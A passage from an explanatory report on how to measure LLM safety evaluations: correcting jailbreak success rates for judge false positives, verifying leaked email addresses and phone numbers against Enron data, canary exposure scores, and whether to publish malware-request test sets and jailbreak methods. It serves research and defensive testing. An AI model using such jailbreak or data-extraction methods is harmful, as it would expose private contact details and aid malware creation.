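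*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. In one of its comparisons, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false positives.

### Strings that look like personal data

Leak counts need a similar correction, because models invent many plausible details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between real and invented details using seven older open models trained on a public dataset that includes the Enron emails. The paper compared the models' outputs with 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from those emails.

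In one test, they sent GPT-Neo 1.3B 5,000 prompts and repeated the run three times:

| Type of data | Different strings with the right format, per run | Matched to the Enron data, per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email addresses | 1,632 | 27 |
| Phone numbers | 939 | 15 |

Counting every string with the right format would have given about 60 times the verified total. This ratio can't be used to convert other counts, because the verified share varies. With another type of prompt, the verified share of email addresses ranged from 0.3% for the smallest model to 7.5% for the largest.

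The verified counts leave out real addresses from other parts of the training data, so Makhlouf and colleagues call them a lower bound on leakage. But they may also include addresses that the model guessed from Enron's naming pattern. Huang, Shao and Chang had excluded such addresses because they could be guessed. The counts are therefore a lower bound on exposed contact details, but not necessarily on memorised ones.

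Dividing 27 by 5,000 also would not give a figure comparable to those from the audits of generated code, because Makhlouf and colleagues counted each address once per run, however many outputs contained it. A count like this grows more slowly as testers send more prompts, because the model repeats addresses already counted.

Leak counts also depend heavily on how often an item is repeated in the training data. Across all their runs, the models reproduced only 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in the data, but 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times. One model could therefore leak more than another simply because its developer removed fewer duplicates.

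### What planted secrets can and can't show

A developer can create known answers by planting canaries, which are invented records containing a secret, in the training data. The developer then knows what each secret is, how often it appeared and when. An output that matches a secret can't be a stranger's real data or a file published later.

Canaries can also reveal memorisation too weak to show up in the model's answers. Testers rank the secret among all possible values by the probability the model gives each one, then calculate

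exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes. If the true code ranks first among them, its exposure is about 13.3, and if it ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 1. A high exposure doesn't guarantee that the model will output the code.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that the design of the canaries strongly affects the result. The researchers fine-tuned models on pairs of inputs and answers, with a secret code in each answer. When the input also contained the code, the models learned to copy it and often couldn't recall it once it was removed from the input. When the researchers hid the code in the input, the models had to learn it from the surrounding details and could become reliable at recalling it later.

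Codes that appeared late in training could also leave a stronger trace than codes that appeared earlier and more often. In one test with Qwen3 1.7B, codes that appeared twice were clearly detectable when other canaries appeared up to 64 times, but the signal vanished when every canary appeared twice. The total number of canaries also differed between these runs, so the repetition of other canaries may not fully explain the difference.

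These results make it risky to apply a canary recovery rate to natural data. A real access key may appear in several unrelated files, next to different code, and its developer usually doesn't know how often. The recovery rates that Zhao and colleagues measured with planted keys therefore apply only to keys presented the same way. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, then hidden, then replaced by another value, to separate copying from recall. They studied only fine-tuning, so their findings may not hold for a model's initial training on public code.

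### Publishing the test materials

Outsiders need the test materials to check a success rate, but some of them can also help attackers. Cheng and colleagues published example code and attack samples, but the Copilot Chat researchers withheld their exact prompts and redacted harmful terms in the paper.

Young and Moody report that all thirteen collections were openly available at release and that none had a policy for removing dangerous material. The claim about availability conflicts with their description of MOCHA, whose makers restrict access to the test requests and supply the training requests only when asked.

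The case for publishing depends on the material. A plain request for malware gives an attacker almost nothing, because anyone who wants malware can ask for it. A tested jailbreak method saves an attacker work, and a finished malicious program may be ready to use. Researchers can reasonably publish most plain requests, but should share working methods only with trusted testers while current products remain vulnerable. A method may be unsafe to publish even after its target is withdrawn, because it may still work on newer models.

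Publishing test requests also helps defenders. Training on MOCHA's requests raised models' refusal rates by up to 32.4% on other tests. However, published requests become less useful for testing once developers train on them, so testers should keep some private.

Young and Moody share the requests in *Code as a Weapon* only with approved users, under a licence that forbids using them to train malware generators. A criminal would ignore the licence, and one approved user could leak the files. Restricting access mainly delays misuse, which is useful if the companies fix the problem in the meantime.

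Testers could share much of what outsiders need without exposing the attack. They could withhold the prompts and harmful outputs but publish the result for each numbered request, the judge's instructions and the human labels. Other researchers could then check the denominators, the effect of repeated attempts and the judge's errors.

### What a sound evaluation should report

Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define what they are measuring and to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and method. Nguyen and colleagues add that competing attacks should get the same number of responses. For a coding assistant, a jailbreak test should report at least:

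- the product version, model, settings and test dates
- the definition of success, with separate rates for explanations, programs and programs that ran
- the number of requests, attempts per request and separate sessions
- the success rate after one attempt and after a stated number of attempts, next to the rate for repeating the plain request equally often
- the judge's error rates on a human-labelled sample that includes both successes and failures

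Testers should report how many outputs they collected in a leak test, how many contained a string with the right format, and how many of those strings they matched to a real source. They should also state whether they counted repeated values once or every time, and how many invented details passed the same check by coincidence. Testers who claim memorisation also need a comparison with details that could not have been in the model's training data.
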